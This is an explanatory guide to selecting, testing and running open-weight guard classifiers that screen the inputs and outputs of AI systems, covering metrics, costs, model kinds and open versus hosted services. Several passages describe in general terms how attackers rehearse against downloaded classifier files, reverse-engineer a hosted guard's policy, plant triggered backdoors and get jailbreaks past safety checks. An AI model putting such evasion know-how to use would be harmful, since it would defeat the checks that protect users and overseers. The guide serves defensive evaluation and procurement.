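# Choosing and vetting open-weight classifier models that protect AI systems in production

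## What is a protection classifier, and how does it reach production?

A protection classifier, also called a guard or guardrail model, reads text or images going into or out of another system and labels them as allowed or not. Organisations that run chatbots, coding assistants or AI agents put them around the main model to catch harmful requests, unsafe answers, private data and prompt injection, which is text that an outsider plants to get the main model to obey it. The classifier only labels content, so its entire output may be a single word or a number between 0 and 1.

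Many organisations download a ready-made open-weight classifier. A model is open-weight if anyone can download and run its parameters, the numbers set by training, whether or not the developer has released the training data and code. A hosted service runs on its provider's servers, and customers send it text over the network. An organisation that downloads a classifier has to do work that the provider of a hosted service would otherwise do: choose the model, check that the files are the right ones, run them, and decide how readily the classifier should raise a flag.

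### One request, two checks

Suppose a customer asks a bank's AI assistant which regular payments will leave the account next week. The question first goes to an input check, where a classifier looks for abuse, attempts to extract other people's data, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The classifier flags nothing, so the main model looks up the account and writes an answer. An output check reads that answer, often together with the question, before the customer sees it. If the main model has pulled up the wrong record and the answer lists a stranger's payments, only the output check can catch the mistake, because nothing in the question was improper.

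Not every product needs to check both inputs and outputs, and a single classifier can score the question and the answer in one call, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA. Blocking a bad request at the input saves the cost of running the main model. Checking the output can delay the answer, since the application may have to hold it back until the classifier has checked it. Mistral, a French AI company, made its classifier Shieldstral partly to moderate the inputs and outputs of the language models in its product Vibe, according to Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* (ROOST is a non-profit that supports open safety tools).

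Classifiers also differ in what they look for. Mozilla.ai's catalogue *Guardrails* groups them under prompt injection, content safety, personal data, hallucination (invented facts), off-topic input, and general judging against criteria the user writes. It lists eleven entries for prompt injection and one for personal data. A bank that worries about both may well end up running two.

When a classifier flags a message, the application around it has to decide whether to block the message, log it, send it to a person or let it through. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announces the company's own open-weight classifier, leaves that decision entirely to developers.

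### Whose rules the classifier applies

A classifier's policy is the set of written rules for what it should flag. In the older approach, as OpenAI describes it, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under the rules, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart without being given the rules. Changing the policy then requires retraining. With newer models such as gpt-oss-safeguard, the buyer supplies the policy as text at run time, along with the item to classify.

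Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a fixed policy and labels each item safe, controversial or unsafe. A model card is the publisher's document describing a model's purpose, training, test results and limits. Qwen3Guard's card lists nine categories of harm, including violence, self-harm, copyright violation and "politically sensitive topics". None of them covers posts about cheating in games, which OpenAI gives as an example of what a gaming forum might want to flag. The full card also appears in QuantFactory's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B-GGUF*, a third party's converted copy of the model.

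Even where the categories fit, the right verdict can depend on the product. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) gives the example of content that is fine in a tool for cybersecurity researchers but harmful on a mental-health platform. So any score for a classifier measures agreement with a particular policy, and a buyer needs to know which policy.

### Counting the mistakes

The usual measures all come from one small table. The figures below come from İSKİ's *Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B-bnb-fp4*, the model card for a compressed copy of Qwen3Guard that Istanbul's water utility made and tested. İSKİ ran it on 1,000 items from BeaverTails, a public dataset in which crowd workers had marked each item as safe or unsafe. Scaled down to 100 items and rounded, the results look like this:

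| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 46 | 12 | 58 |
| Harmless items | 4 | 38 | 42 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, is 46 / 58, or 79%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, is 4 / 42, or about 10%. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 46 / 50, or 92%. Google's teaching material for developers defines all three the same way. Many published comparisons combine recall and precision into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here the F1 score is 85%.

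Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 84% in this table. It can be misleading when harm is rare. Google points out that if 1% of items are harmful, a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate even though it misses every harmful item.

Precision has a related weakness because it depends on the base rate, the share of real traffic that is harmful. More than half of the items in the table are harmful, a much higher share than most products would see. In ToxicChat, a dataset of real prompts to a public chatbot, Artificial Analysis puts the toxic share at roughly 7%. If the classifier kept the same recall and false-positive rate on 1,000 such prompts, it would catch about 56 of the 70 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 95 of the 930 harmless ones, so only a little over a third of its flags would be right. The real figure would probably be better, since İSKİ warns that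 the harmless items in BeaverTails are unusually hard to tell from harmful ones. Even so, a buyer can learn very little from the table's 92% about how many flags will be false alarms in production.

All of these numbers also depend on the threshold, the score above which the application flags an item. By default, the Istanbul copy gives whichever of its three labels scores highest. İSKİ also tried a looser rule, which flags an item when its scores for "unsafe" and "controversial" add up to at least 0.30. Recall rose from 79.7% to 86.3%, and the false-positive rate rose from 10.3% to 19.3%. The looser rule caught about 38 more harmful items in the thousand and wrongly flagged about 39 more harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful item and how bad it is to annoy a customer, which a buyer can't determine from a benchmark.

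### Publishers, base models and families

By late 2026 the main publishers of open-weight protection classifiers include Meta (Llama Guard), Google (ShieldGemma), IBM (Granite Guardian), NVIDIA (the Nemotron safety models), OpenAI (gpt-oss-safeguard), Alibaba (Qwen3Guard), Mistral (Shieldstral) and the Allen Institute for AI, or AI2 (WildGuard). Smaller firms publish them too. Zentropi announced a new open-weight model in October in *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026). *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) presents Musubi's PolicyLM alongside a personal-data classifier from the games company Roblox.

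Most of these publishers took a base model, a general model that already handles language, and trained it further on examples of safe and unsafe content. Models that share a base model or architecture form a model family. They usually also share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model processes.

The publisher's name doesn't reliably show which model a classifier was built on. NVIDIA built one of its classifiers on Meta's Llama 3.1, and AI2 built WildGuard on a model from Mistral, according to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark paper on the safety of reasoning models. A classifier can also be built from another classifier. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised fields, traces the two Aegis-Guard classifiers to Llama Guard, which Meta had made from Llama 2. A buyer who runs Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard side by side, hoping that one will catch what the other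 misses, may therefore gain less than expected, because one was built from the other.

### From base model to threshold

Turning a base model into a working check takes several steps, and different people control them. The Istanbul copy of Qwen3Guard illustrates nearly all of these steps.

Qwen (2025) built Qwen3Guard on its own general model, Qwen3. The developer of a base model controls how it is made but not everything in its training data. The Coalition for Secure AI warns in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that attackers can put malicious content on web pages that developers later collect as training data.

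The classifier's publisher controls the further training. Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million prompts and responses with safety labels. Mistral fine-tuned separate versions of its model on public data and on generated examples, then merged them with the base model. The labels may follow a definition of harm that the buyer does not share, or the examples may leave out the kind of traffic the buyer has.

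Anyone can then convert an open-weight model, which means rewriting its files so that other programs can load them, or quantise it, which means storing its parameters at lower precision so that it runs faster or in less memory. İSKİ cut the storage for the classifier's parameters from 8.05 to 2.67 gigabytes so that the classifier could run on the same graphics card as a main model.

Quantization can change some of a classifier's verdicts. In a trial of 24 items, one 4-bit format gave acceptable verdicts on all of them, while another of the same size downgraded a Turkish-language jailbreak from "unsafe" to "controversial". İSKİ calls this a single miss on a tiny test, though it occurred in all three configurations of that format. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) suggests why an overall score can hide such changes. In its experiments on general classifiers, they clustered among the items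 on which the original model was nearly undecided.

The files then go onto a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people download models. Whoever holds the account controls the files, the hub's operator controls the site, and a stranger can upload an altered copy under a familiar name. Even a copy uploaded in good faith can mislead people about its performance. For example, QuantFactory's page offers versions at 2 to 8 bits but displays Qwen's original model card, whose favorable claims about performance refer to the version that Qwen released.

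Loading code turns the files into a working model in memory. Usually it comes from a standard library, whose maintainers control it. The Istanbul copy also needs code that Qwen wrote, which arrives with the download and runs only if the buyer switches on a setting named `trust_remote_code`. A buyer who does so lets someone else's program run on the organisation's machine, and so depends on that program being both honest and in working order. (Version 5 of the standard library breaks this one, İSKİ reports.)

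Serving software keeps the model running and feeds it requests. Its developers decide which models it supports, and the buyer's engineers configure it. vLLM, a widely used serving program, cannot run the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which checks an answer while the main model is still writing it. vLLM can run the other version, and Qwen gives instructions for doing so, but a buyer who switches to it loses the ability to check answers as they are written.

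A configuration mistake can do damage that is harder to notice. Qwen3Guard has its own tokenizer, so the main model's token IDs could stand for different words in the classifier's vocabulary. İSKİ therefore tells users to pass Qwen3Guard the main model's answer as text.

In the last step, the buyer sets the threshold. A setting that looks best on a public dataset may block far too many ordinary customers, and İSKİ advises buyers to measure the false-positive rate on their own harmless traffic before lowering the threshold.

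### Two separate risks

Some of these failures occur in the genuine model, with the parameters its publisher released. It misses harmful items or flags harmless ones because of its base model, its training, its policy or the way the buyer runs it. Others occur because the files differ from the ones the publisher released, or because they contain something the buyer never agreed to run.

To check for the first risk, a buyer runs the classifier on labelled examples and counts its errors, as in the table above. To check for the second, the buyer compares the files with a digital fingerprint or signature from the publisher. Neither check can replace the other. A perfect copy of the classifier in the table would still miss a fifth of the harmful items. A copy altered by an attacker might do as well as the original on every ordinary test, because a backdoor (behaviour planted in a model) appears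 only when a chosen trigger is present. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that such changes are hard to detect.

The Istanbul copy falls between the two. İSKİ states which model it started from, what it changed and what it left alone, so it is not presenting the copy as the original. But the parameters are no longer Qwen's, so they will not match a fingerprint of Qwen's files, and Qwen's test results do not automatically apply. A buyer who prefers the smaller copy therefore has to check the download against what İSKİ published and run the accuracy tests on that copy, with the serving software and threshold it will use in production.

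## What kinds of open-weight protection model are there, and what does each cost?

There are four main kinds of open-weight protection model. Encoder classifiers turn a text directly into a score. Generative guards write a short verdict based on a list of harms fixed in training. Reasoning models take a policy with every request and write out how it applies before giving a label. Decision models also take a policy with every request, but they return a score without writing anything. The kind of model largely determines how much computing each check needs and how hard it is to change the rules later.

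### How each kind reaches a verdict

Suppose a gaming forum wants to catch people who sell cheats, and a user posts "Aimbot for sale, message me". (An aimbot is a program that aims a player's weapon automatically.)

An encoder classifier splits the post into tokens and converts each one into a list of numbers, which its network adjusts using all the other tokens, both earlier and later ones. A final layer turns the result into a score between 0 and 1 for each of the classifier's labels, and the application compares the scores with its threshold. This takes one pass through a small network. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which is used to detect attacks on the main model, has only 86 million parameters. But the forum gets a score for cheating only if someone trained the classifier to give one. Some newer encoders are more flexible, such as the 0.3-billion-parameter model in *GLiGuard* (2026),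 which takes a schema, or structured list of labels, together with the text.

A generative guard is a language model like those that run chatbots, so its verdict is text. The serving software first puts the post into a template. NVIDIA's template for Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3, which Artificial Analysis reproduces, lists 23 categories of harm. The model has to rate the user's message and the assistant's reply, and name the categories violated. It processes the template and the post together, then generates its answer one token at a time, running the whole network again for each token. None of the categories mentions cheating in games, so whether the model flags the aimbot would depend on whether it treats the post as "Fraud/Deception" or "Other".

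With a reasoning model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, the forum writes the policy itself. It sends the policy as standing instructions and the post as the message to judge. The policy Artificial Analysis wrote to test the model contains instructions, definitions, criteria, labeled examples, and an output format. The model generates a chain of thought about how the policy applies to the post, and then the label. Engineers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, tried the smaller version on requests of about 200 tokens, and it generated about 100 tokens for each, according to their notes on Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker.

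The chain of thought can help a moderator explain a decision, but it isn't a dependable record. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that it can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply.

A decision model works from a question. For Shieldstral, the forum might write "Does this message offer cheats for a game?", along with a line about context and strictness. The model processes these and the post in a single pass. A language model normally gives a raw score to every token that could come next, but *Shieldstral* (2026), Mistral's paper on the model, uses only the raw scores for "yes" and "no":

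score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If the raw score is 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 0.88. The paper's threshold is 0.5, so the application would flag the post.

Mistral trained the model on pairs so that it would follow the question rather than just react to unpleasant content. In each pair, the same harmful text appears once with a question about the harm it contains, labelled "yes", and once with a question about a related harm it does not contain, labelled "no". Mistral reports that training only on public safety datasets gave an F1 score of 61% on unseen policies, and that adding generated pairs like these raised it to 84%.

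Shieldstral answers one question per call, so a forum with ten rules has to make ten calls for every post. PolicyLM and CoPE-B-S1 return scores for several rules in one pass, but when several questions share a prompt, the answer to one can affect the answer to another. Zentropi says it trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep the answers independent, but still suggests rerunning low-confidence decisions individually before taking a sensitive action.

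### Which kind is each model?

One brand name can cover different kinds of model. The Nemotron safety model with the 23 categories is a generative guard with a fixed list, like Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. NVIDIA also publishes Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, which accepts a custom policy and lets the user switch reasoning on or off. Nemotron 3.5 accepts custom policies too. A buyer who reads that "Nemotron" did well in a test needs to know which model was tested and in which mode.

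IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 also accepts the buyer's own criteria and runs with or without reasoning. ShieldGemma, released in 2024, takes a written guideline and returns a score, so it works much like a decision model, although it predates the term. PolicyLM, at least in its earlier 1-billion-parameter version, can apply either the buyer's own policy or a fixed list of harms. *PolicyLM-1B*, a page from Baseten, which hosts the model, gives the default as a fixed list from NVIDIA, so a buyer who keeps the default isn't applying its own policy.

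The term "decision model" became popular through general-purpose products. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) name TypeSafe's Jev as the first, followed by products from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI. They found that many people leave the threshold at its default of 0.50 without checking whether that suits the task.

### How long a verdict takes

Generated text accounts for much of the difference in speed. A model can process all its input tokens in parallel, but it has to produce output tokens one after another. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) compares a reasoning guard with a second model trained to keep the intermediate steps as internal numbers instead of writing them out. On an NVIDIA H100 graphics card, the second model reached a bare verdict 133 times faster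 than the first when each handled one request at a time, and 23 times faster with batches of 50 requests.

A detailed policy lengthens the input and is often much longer than the message it applies to. But the policy stays the same between requests, so the serving software can process it once and store the result. In the production system described in *Persona Guardrail* (2026), the instructions and policy make up about 93% of the input, and the guard answers with a single token. Its median response time was 19 to 25 milliseconds at loads of 5 to 50 requests a second. On Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikimedia's engineers listed storing the processed policy among ways to speed up gpt-oss-safeguard and expected a "big win" from it.

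*DeepContext* (2026) provides the most useful side-by-side timings of well-known models, alongside results for its own detector. The tests ran on an NVIDIA A100, according to the results site Wizwand. Prompt Guard 2 averaged 4 milliseconds per turn of conversation, Llama Guard 4 took 43, Qwen3Guard 8B took 64, and Granite Guardian 3.3 took 125. In Wikimedia's test, on a different card, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b needed about a second. Guards that only write a short label are thus far faster than the "seconds per check" that Ponak and colleagues give for generative models, though that description may be fair for reasoning models.

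The same model can be much slower on another machine. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) ran Llama Guard 4 on a rented server with eight V100 cards, a design NVIDIA introduced in 2017. The median response time was 718 to 917 milliseconds, at least 16 times the figure in *DeepContext*. Traffic also affects response time. A compact encoder in *GLiNER Guard* (2026) handled 194 requests a second, but the median request took 480 milliseconds, presumably because requests had to queue. A buyer who sees "4 milliseconds" in a paper should check which card was used and how many requests the server was handling at once.

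### What a verdict costs

The cost per decision is the hourly price of the machine divided by the number of decisions it makes in an hour. The server with eight V100s cost $22.03 an hour. Ettin-150, an encoder with about 150 million parameters, made 244.8 decisions a second on it, or about 881,000 an hour, which comes to 2.5 cents per 1,000 decisions. Llama Guard 4 made 1.31 decisions a second, which comes to $4.67 per 1,000. Both figures are for a server that is busy all the time, and they double if it is idle half the day. The Ettin models can also run without a graphics card, on a machine that costs $0.25 an hour.

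That gap of nearly 190 to 1 is probably an extreme case, given how slowly Llama Guard 4 ran on those cards. *Opir* (2026) introduces a set of encoders and compares them with the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron guard on texts of 1,024 tokens. The fastest encoder, Opir-edge, took 9 milliseconds against Nemotron's 98 and handled 499 texts a second against 62. Opir-multitask-large took 26 milliseconds but handled only 51 texts a second. The paper describes all four of its encoders as at least ten times faster than Nemotron, which doesn't match these numbers. On the same machine, the larger encoder would give quicker answers than Nemotron at a slightly higher cost per decision.

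The closest thing to a price list for decision models covers general tasks, not safety. *Jev-class models* (2026), published by Benchmark Heaven, a small site still in beta, puts Jev at 4 cents per 1,000 decisions and estimates 0.3 to 13 cents for smaller alternatives. GPT-5.6 Luna, an ordinary language model set to low reasoning effort, cost 24 cents on the same tasks.

The table below brings the measured figures together. An asterisk marks a vendor's own figure or claim, and a dash marks a missing one.

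| Model and parameters | Kind | Latency and hardware | Cost or work per decision | Inputs and languages | To change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, 86 million | Encoder | 4 ms, A100 | One pass | Text | Retrain |
| Ettin-150, 150 million | Encoder | 3.6 ms, V100 server | $0.025 per 1,000 | Text | Retrain |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | Generative guard | 43 ms, A100; 718 ms, V100 server | $4.67 per 1,000, V100 server | Text and images | Retrain |
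| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | Generative guard | 64 ms, A100 | One pass and a short verdict | Text; 119 languages* | Retrain |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, 21 billion | Reasoning model | About 1 s, AMD MI210 | One pass and about 100 tokens | Text; 14 languages, tested only in chat* | Edit the policy |
| CoPE, 9 billion (forerunner of CoPE-B-S1) | Decision model | Under 200 ms, A100* | One pass per policy | Text | Edit the policy |
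| Shieldstral, 3 billion | Decision model | — | One pass per question | Text and images; 12 languages* | Edit the question |
| PolicyLM, 1.7 billion | Decision model | — | One pass for several rules* | Text | Edit the policy |

The CoPE figure comes from *CoPE* (2025), Zentropi's paper on the earlier model. The count of 12 languages for Shieldstral comes from its model card, which the hosting company FriendliAI reposts.

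A buyer can't choose hardware from the parameter count alone. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b has 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion of them for any one token, and its files come quantised, so it took up just 14.3 gibibytes of memory in Wikimedia's test. Mistral says Shieldstral, at a seventh of the size, runs on a single 16-gigabyte GPU. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the model card for another forerunner of CoPE-B-S1, specifies an 80-gigabyte GPU because the parameters alone take up about 52 gigabytes, yet it claims the speed of a 4-billion-parameter model. A bigger model doesn't necessarily catch more harmful content either. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard had the highest recall of 14 models.

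The language figures in the table need careful reading because supporting a language can mean several things. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but it used general-knowledge questions in a chat, and it notes that this does not directly measure classification. At the highest reasoning effort, the 20b model scored 82% in Spanish and 53% in Yoruba on these questions. Covering more languages can also slow a model down. The multilingual version of Opir-edge took 16 milliseconds, compared with 9 for the standard version.

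### Does reading the policy make a better classifier?

Editing a policy is easy, but a reasoning or decision model may not follow the new rules well. Ponak found that Shieldstral did better with detailed, explicit policies than with short ones. Ponak also warns that a model can do well on a safety benchmark because its built-in judgement matches the policy, but go wrong when a custom rule departs from that judgement.

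Mistral tested this with 52 categories of harm that differ from the ones Shieldstral was trained on. For each category it generated one text that fits and one that fits only a neighbouring category, so a model that flags anything harmful would get half of them wrong. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 score of 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. The test may have favoured Shieldstral, because Mistral designed it and generated the texts in much the same way as part of Shieldstral's training data, though with different categories and language models. The reasoning model still scored 2.8 points higher, but that is a small lead given that it generates a long chain of thought and Shieldstral needs only one token.

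Applying several policies at once is much harder. In an internal test, OpenAI gave the models several policies together and counted an answer as correct only if it had the right label for every policy. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was correct on 46% of items and the 20b version on 44%. Because one wrong label makes the whole answer wrong, these figures understate how often the models get individual labels right. They still suggest that a buyer shouldn't assume an entire rulebook will work in one prompt.

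OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard working directly from the policy, and it suggests training one when a buyer needs better performance on "more complex risks". Labelled examples may help with complex cases, where one might expect reasoning to matter more, because they contain many small judgements that nobody wrote into the policy. Many buyers can't follow this advice because they don't have tens of thousands of labelled examples.

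*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026), written for the software company Red Hat, directly compares the decision model Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. It presents a choice between the flexibility of a language model as a judge and the reliability and portability of traditional guardrails. But Jev is a hosted service, so the comparison can't show how fast or cheap Shieldstral or PolicyLM would be on a buyer's own machine.

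### Matching the kind to the need

ROOST and Musubi published a guide to choosing open safety models in October 2026. Its first part is built around four questions: how accurate a model is on the buyer's own policy, what it costs at the buyer's scale, how fast it is, and how easily the buyer can adjust it as the policy changes. Musubi sells moderation tools and released its PolicyLM alongside the guide, but the questions don't favour any one kind of model.

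Encoders are cheaper and faster, which favours them when the target is stable and well defined, such as prompt injection or personal data, and when the classifier has to check every message. *DeepContext* points out that small encoders that score one message at a time miss harm that builds up over several turns. A buyer worried about long conversations needs a model that can process more than the latest message.

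A generative guard with a fixed list of categories suits a general chatbot whose owner is happy with the publisher's choices. It needs no policy writing or training, and Llama Guard 4 also handles images. This kind of guard would be a poor choice for the gaming forum.

If buyers write their own rules and change them often, being able to steer the model matters most, and the choice is between a decision model and a reasoning model. Live chat leaves little time for a check, and Musubi says PolicyLM is fast enough for it. A reasoning model makes more sense for appeals, account bans and other cases where a moderator wants to see the model's reasoning and can wait a second or more for it. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikimedia's engineers tested gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model, and then wrote server code for CoPE-B-A4B, a decision model that answers with a single 0 or 1.

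Published tables can't show how accurate a model will be on the buyer's own policy. OpenAI's advice favours a trained classifier for a buyer with plenty of labelled data and a rule that seldom changes.

### Cascades

A buyer can also combine two kinds. In a cascade, a small, inexpensive model checks everything and passes only the hard cases to a larger one. The application might allow any message that the small model scores below 0.2, flag any that it scores above 0.8, and send the rest to the larger model.

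A cascade depends on most inputs being easy. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues) reports that a smaller guard can reliably handle many inputs and that only a small fraction need the larger model. The smaller guard often does badly on that fraction, so the cascade has to identify those inputs. SafeRoute does this by choosing between the two models for each input.

In a cascade, the average cost per message is the small model's cost plus the larger model's cost multiplied by the share of messages passed on. At the V100 server's prices, a service with a million messages a day would pay about $4,670 a day to send everything to Llama Guard 4, or $25 to send everything to Ettin-150. A cascade that passes on 5% of messages would cost $25 plus 5% of $4,670, or about $259, which is 94% less than using Llama Guard 4 alone. If more of the small model's results are uncertain and it passes on 20%, the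 cost rises to about $959.

A cascade saves less when its two models take similar amounts of machine time. In the *Opir* test, Nemotron took about 16 milliseconds per text and Opir-edge about 2. If Opir-edge ran first and passed 5% of texts to Nemotron, the cascade would average about 2.8 milliseconds per text, still more than four-fifths less than Nemotron alone. Opir-multitask-large took about 20 milliseconds per text, so a cascade that ran it first would use more machine time than running Nemotron on everything.

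The small model also limits a cascade's recall. If 10,000 of the million messages are harmful and the small model scores 500 of them below 0.2, those 500 get through however good the larger model is. This is a reason to set the lower threshold cautiously and accept a larger bill. The larger model also adds little if it tends to make the same mistakes as the small one.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for Safety Reasoner, a separate reasoning classifier that it runs internally. Smaller, faster classifiers select the content for Safety Reasoner to assess. In some cases, Safety Reasoner runs in the background while the user carries on, and OpenAI intervenes afterwards if it finds something unsafe. This keeps the product fast, but a user may see unsafe content before the check finishes. A bank might not accept that for an answer containing somebody else's payments.

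A cascade also can't reliably enforce a rule added at run time unless its first model can apply that rule. Suppose the gaming forum puts an ordinary encoder in front of gpt-oss-safeguard and then adds its rule against selling cheats. The reasoning model gets the new rule immediately, but the encoder hasn't been trained on it. The encoder gives the aimbot post a low score and lets it through, so the reasoning model never receives it. The forum would have to retrain the encoder, or replace it with a decision model and give both models the same policy. If the decision model is accurate enough on its own, the forum may not need the reasoning model.

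## Is a classifier that anyone can download riskier than a hosted service?

An open-weight classifier is easier to attack than a hosted one because attackers can download it. It is also much easier to test, so a careful buyer can find many of its weaknesses before attackers do. Which effect matters more depends on who is likely to attack the product and whether the buyer will use the extra access to test it.

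### An attacker with the same files

Suppose the bank guards its assistant with an unmodified copy of Qwen3Guard. An attacker who knows or guesses this can run the same files on a rented machine and test messages there for as long as it takes. The bank would see only the message that finally got through in its logs. If the bank used a hosted service, the attacker would have to test messages on the bank's own assistant or through an account with the provider, and either company might notice. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) recommends watching for suspicious patterns of queries and withholding answers when they appear.

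The files also give an attacker more than unlimited attempts. According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), publishing a model's architecture and parameters makes strictly stronger attacks possible. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, cites research in which attackers who adapted to a defence succeeded almost every time against leading safety-trained language models. (Those were models that answer users, not protection classifiers.)

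Outsiders can test a hosted classifier too. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. Anyone with an account can see how it scores a message, and OpenAI can't tell which company's product they have in mind. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* found that outsiders can closely approximate a guard's policy with modest resources, even when the guard is hidden behind another system. Hosting therefore makes rehearsing an attack slower and easier to detect, but this helps only if somebody monitors the requests.

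### What a buyer can do with the files

Buyers can also run their own tests on a classifier they download. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, needed more than five million queries to measure where the services flagged too much or too little. For two of the services, Google's Perspective API and Microsoft's Content Moderator, estimating how much each word contributed to a score took two weeks of continuous requests. A buyer with its own copy of a classifier can run the same analysis as fast as its hardware allows, and can also examine the parameters, which the auditors couldn't.

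Outside researchers benefit in the same way. Young downloaded ten guard models from Hugging Face and ran 1,445 prompts through each on a single graphics card, without needing anyone's permission. All ten did worse on newly written prompts than on prompts from public datasets, which a buyer would want to know before launch.

Running the classifier in house also keeps the data there. This matters most for the output check. If the bank's assistant has pulled up a stranger's payments, a hosted classifier can catch the mistake only after the bank has sent those payments to another company. The contract then determines what that company may do with the text. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, since replaced, barred it from using customers' content to improve its services without their consent, but allowed it to use the content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Google Cloud's standard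 online terms allow people to review prompts to its hosted generative models if its abuse classifiers flag them. Some larger customers have contracts that rule this out.

An organization can keep its data in house without necessarily accepting a worse model. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, 2026) compared three open-weight and four proprietary language models on posts from the social network Bluesky. The open-weight models caught 81% to 97% of the harmful posts and correctly passed 91% to 100% of the harmless ones. The proprietary models caught 72% to 98% and correctly passed 93% to 99%. These were general-purpose models, so the result is only indirect evidence about classifiers that protect AI systems.

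Finally, the buyer can retrain the model. A company's own labels usually contain errors, but *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) suggests that a small encoder can tolerate them. With 10% of its training labels deliberately made wrong, a 395-million-parameter encoder had an F1 score of 82.2%, about the same as a 1-billion-parameter reasoning guard trained on clean labels. With 30% wrong, it still scored 80.6%. These errors were random, but real labellers tend to get the same hard cases wrong, which could reduce accuracy more. Retraining can also make a classifier less accurate on harms it used to catch.

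### Hosted services change

OpenAI tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint, and that rules based on the model's scores may need recalibrating. If the bank blocks messages that score above 0.4, and an upgrade moves a typical threat from 0.45 to 0.35, the bank will start letting such threats through even though nobody there has changed anything.

Providers don't announce every change. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly sent a set of 3,121 texts to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, two of OpenAI's language models and DeepSeek's service. Over the summer of 2025, it confirmed changes the companies had announced and detected others they hadn't. A 2023 study by Pozzobon, summarised in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), found that Perspective API's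 scores varied enough over time to change which language models ranked as less toxic.

OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* refers to the model as "Omni-moderation-2024-09-26", and a buyer who can request that version by name should be a little safer than one who requests the latest. But *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits, notes that a provider can change the safety filters, default settings or infrastructure around a model without changing the model itself. The provider can also withdraw the model. In either case, the buyer's old test result no longer describes the service, and the buyer can't tell that from the result.

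Contracts offer limited protection. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to notify customers only if an update "materially reduces" what the service does, and a customer who objected could then leave. A small drop in recall on one category might not meet that threshold. Even a very popular service can be withdrawn. Google decided to close Perspective, which by its own count had been processing 500 million requests a day, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) draws lessons from that decision.

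Many changes to hosted models are improvements. The model announced in OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* handled images as well as text, was more accurate than its predecessor, especially in languages other than English, and was free to use. A buyer who stays on one version of an open-weight model misses such upgrades and keeps that version's weaknesses. If somebody publishes a way to bypass it, the buyer has to notice and replace the model, whereas the provider of a hosted model can fix it for all customers at once.

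### Who allows adversarial testing?

Running labelled examples through a service and counting the errors is rarely a problem, but trying to defeat the service may be. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They allow evaluation and benchmarking within those limits, and OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case. The bank could measure how often the moderation endpoint flags its customers' messages, but it should get written permission before hiring a team to try to bypass the endpoint.

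The same policies limit how a buyer can replace a hosted service. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' outputs, including labels and scores, to train a substitute for its models or services. A company that has used the moderation endpoint for two years probably can't train its own replacement on the labels and scores it has collected, unless its contract allows it.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, similarly bars customers from intentionally circumventing safety filters in its AI services (AWS, 2025). It also requires customers who use the services for consequential decisions, such as lending, to evaluate the risks and put suitable testing in place. A bank could reasonably be unsure how to test thoroughly without breaking the rule against circumvention, and should ask AWS.

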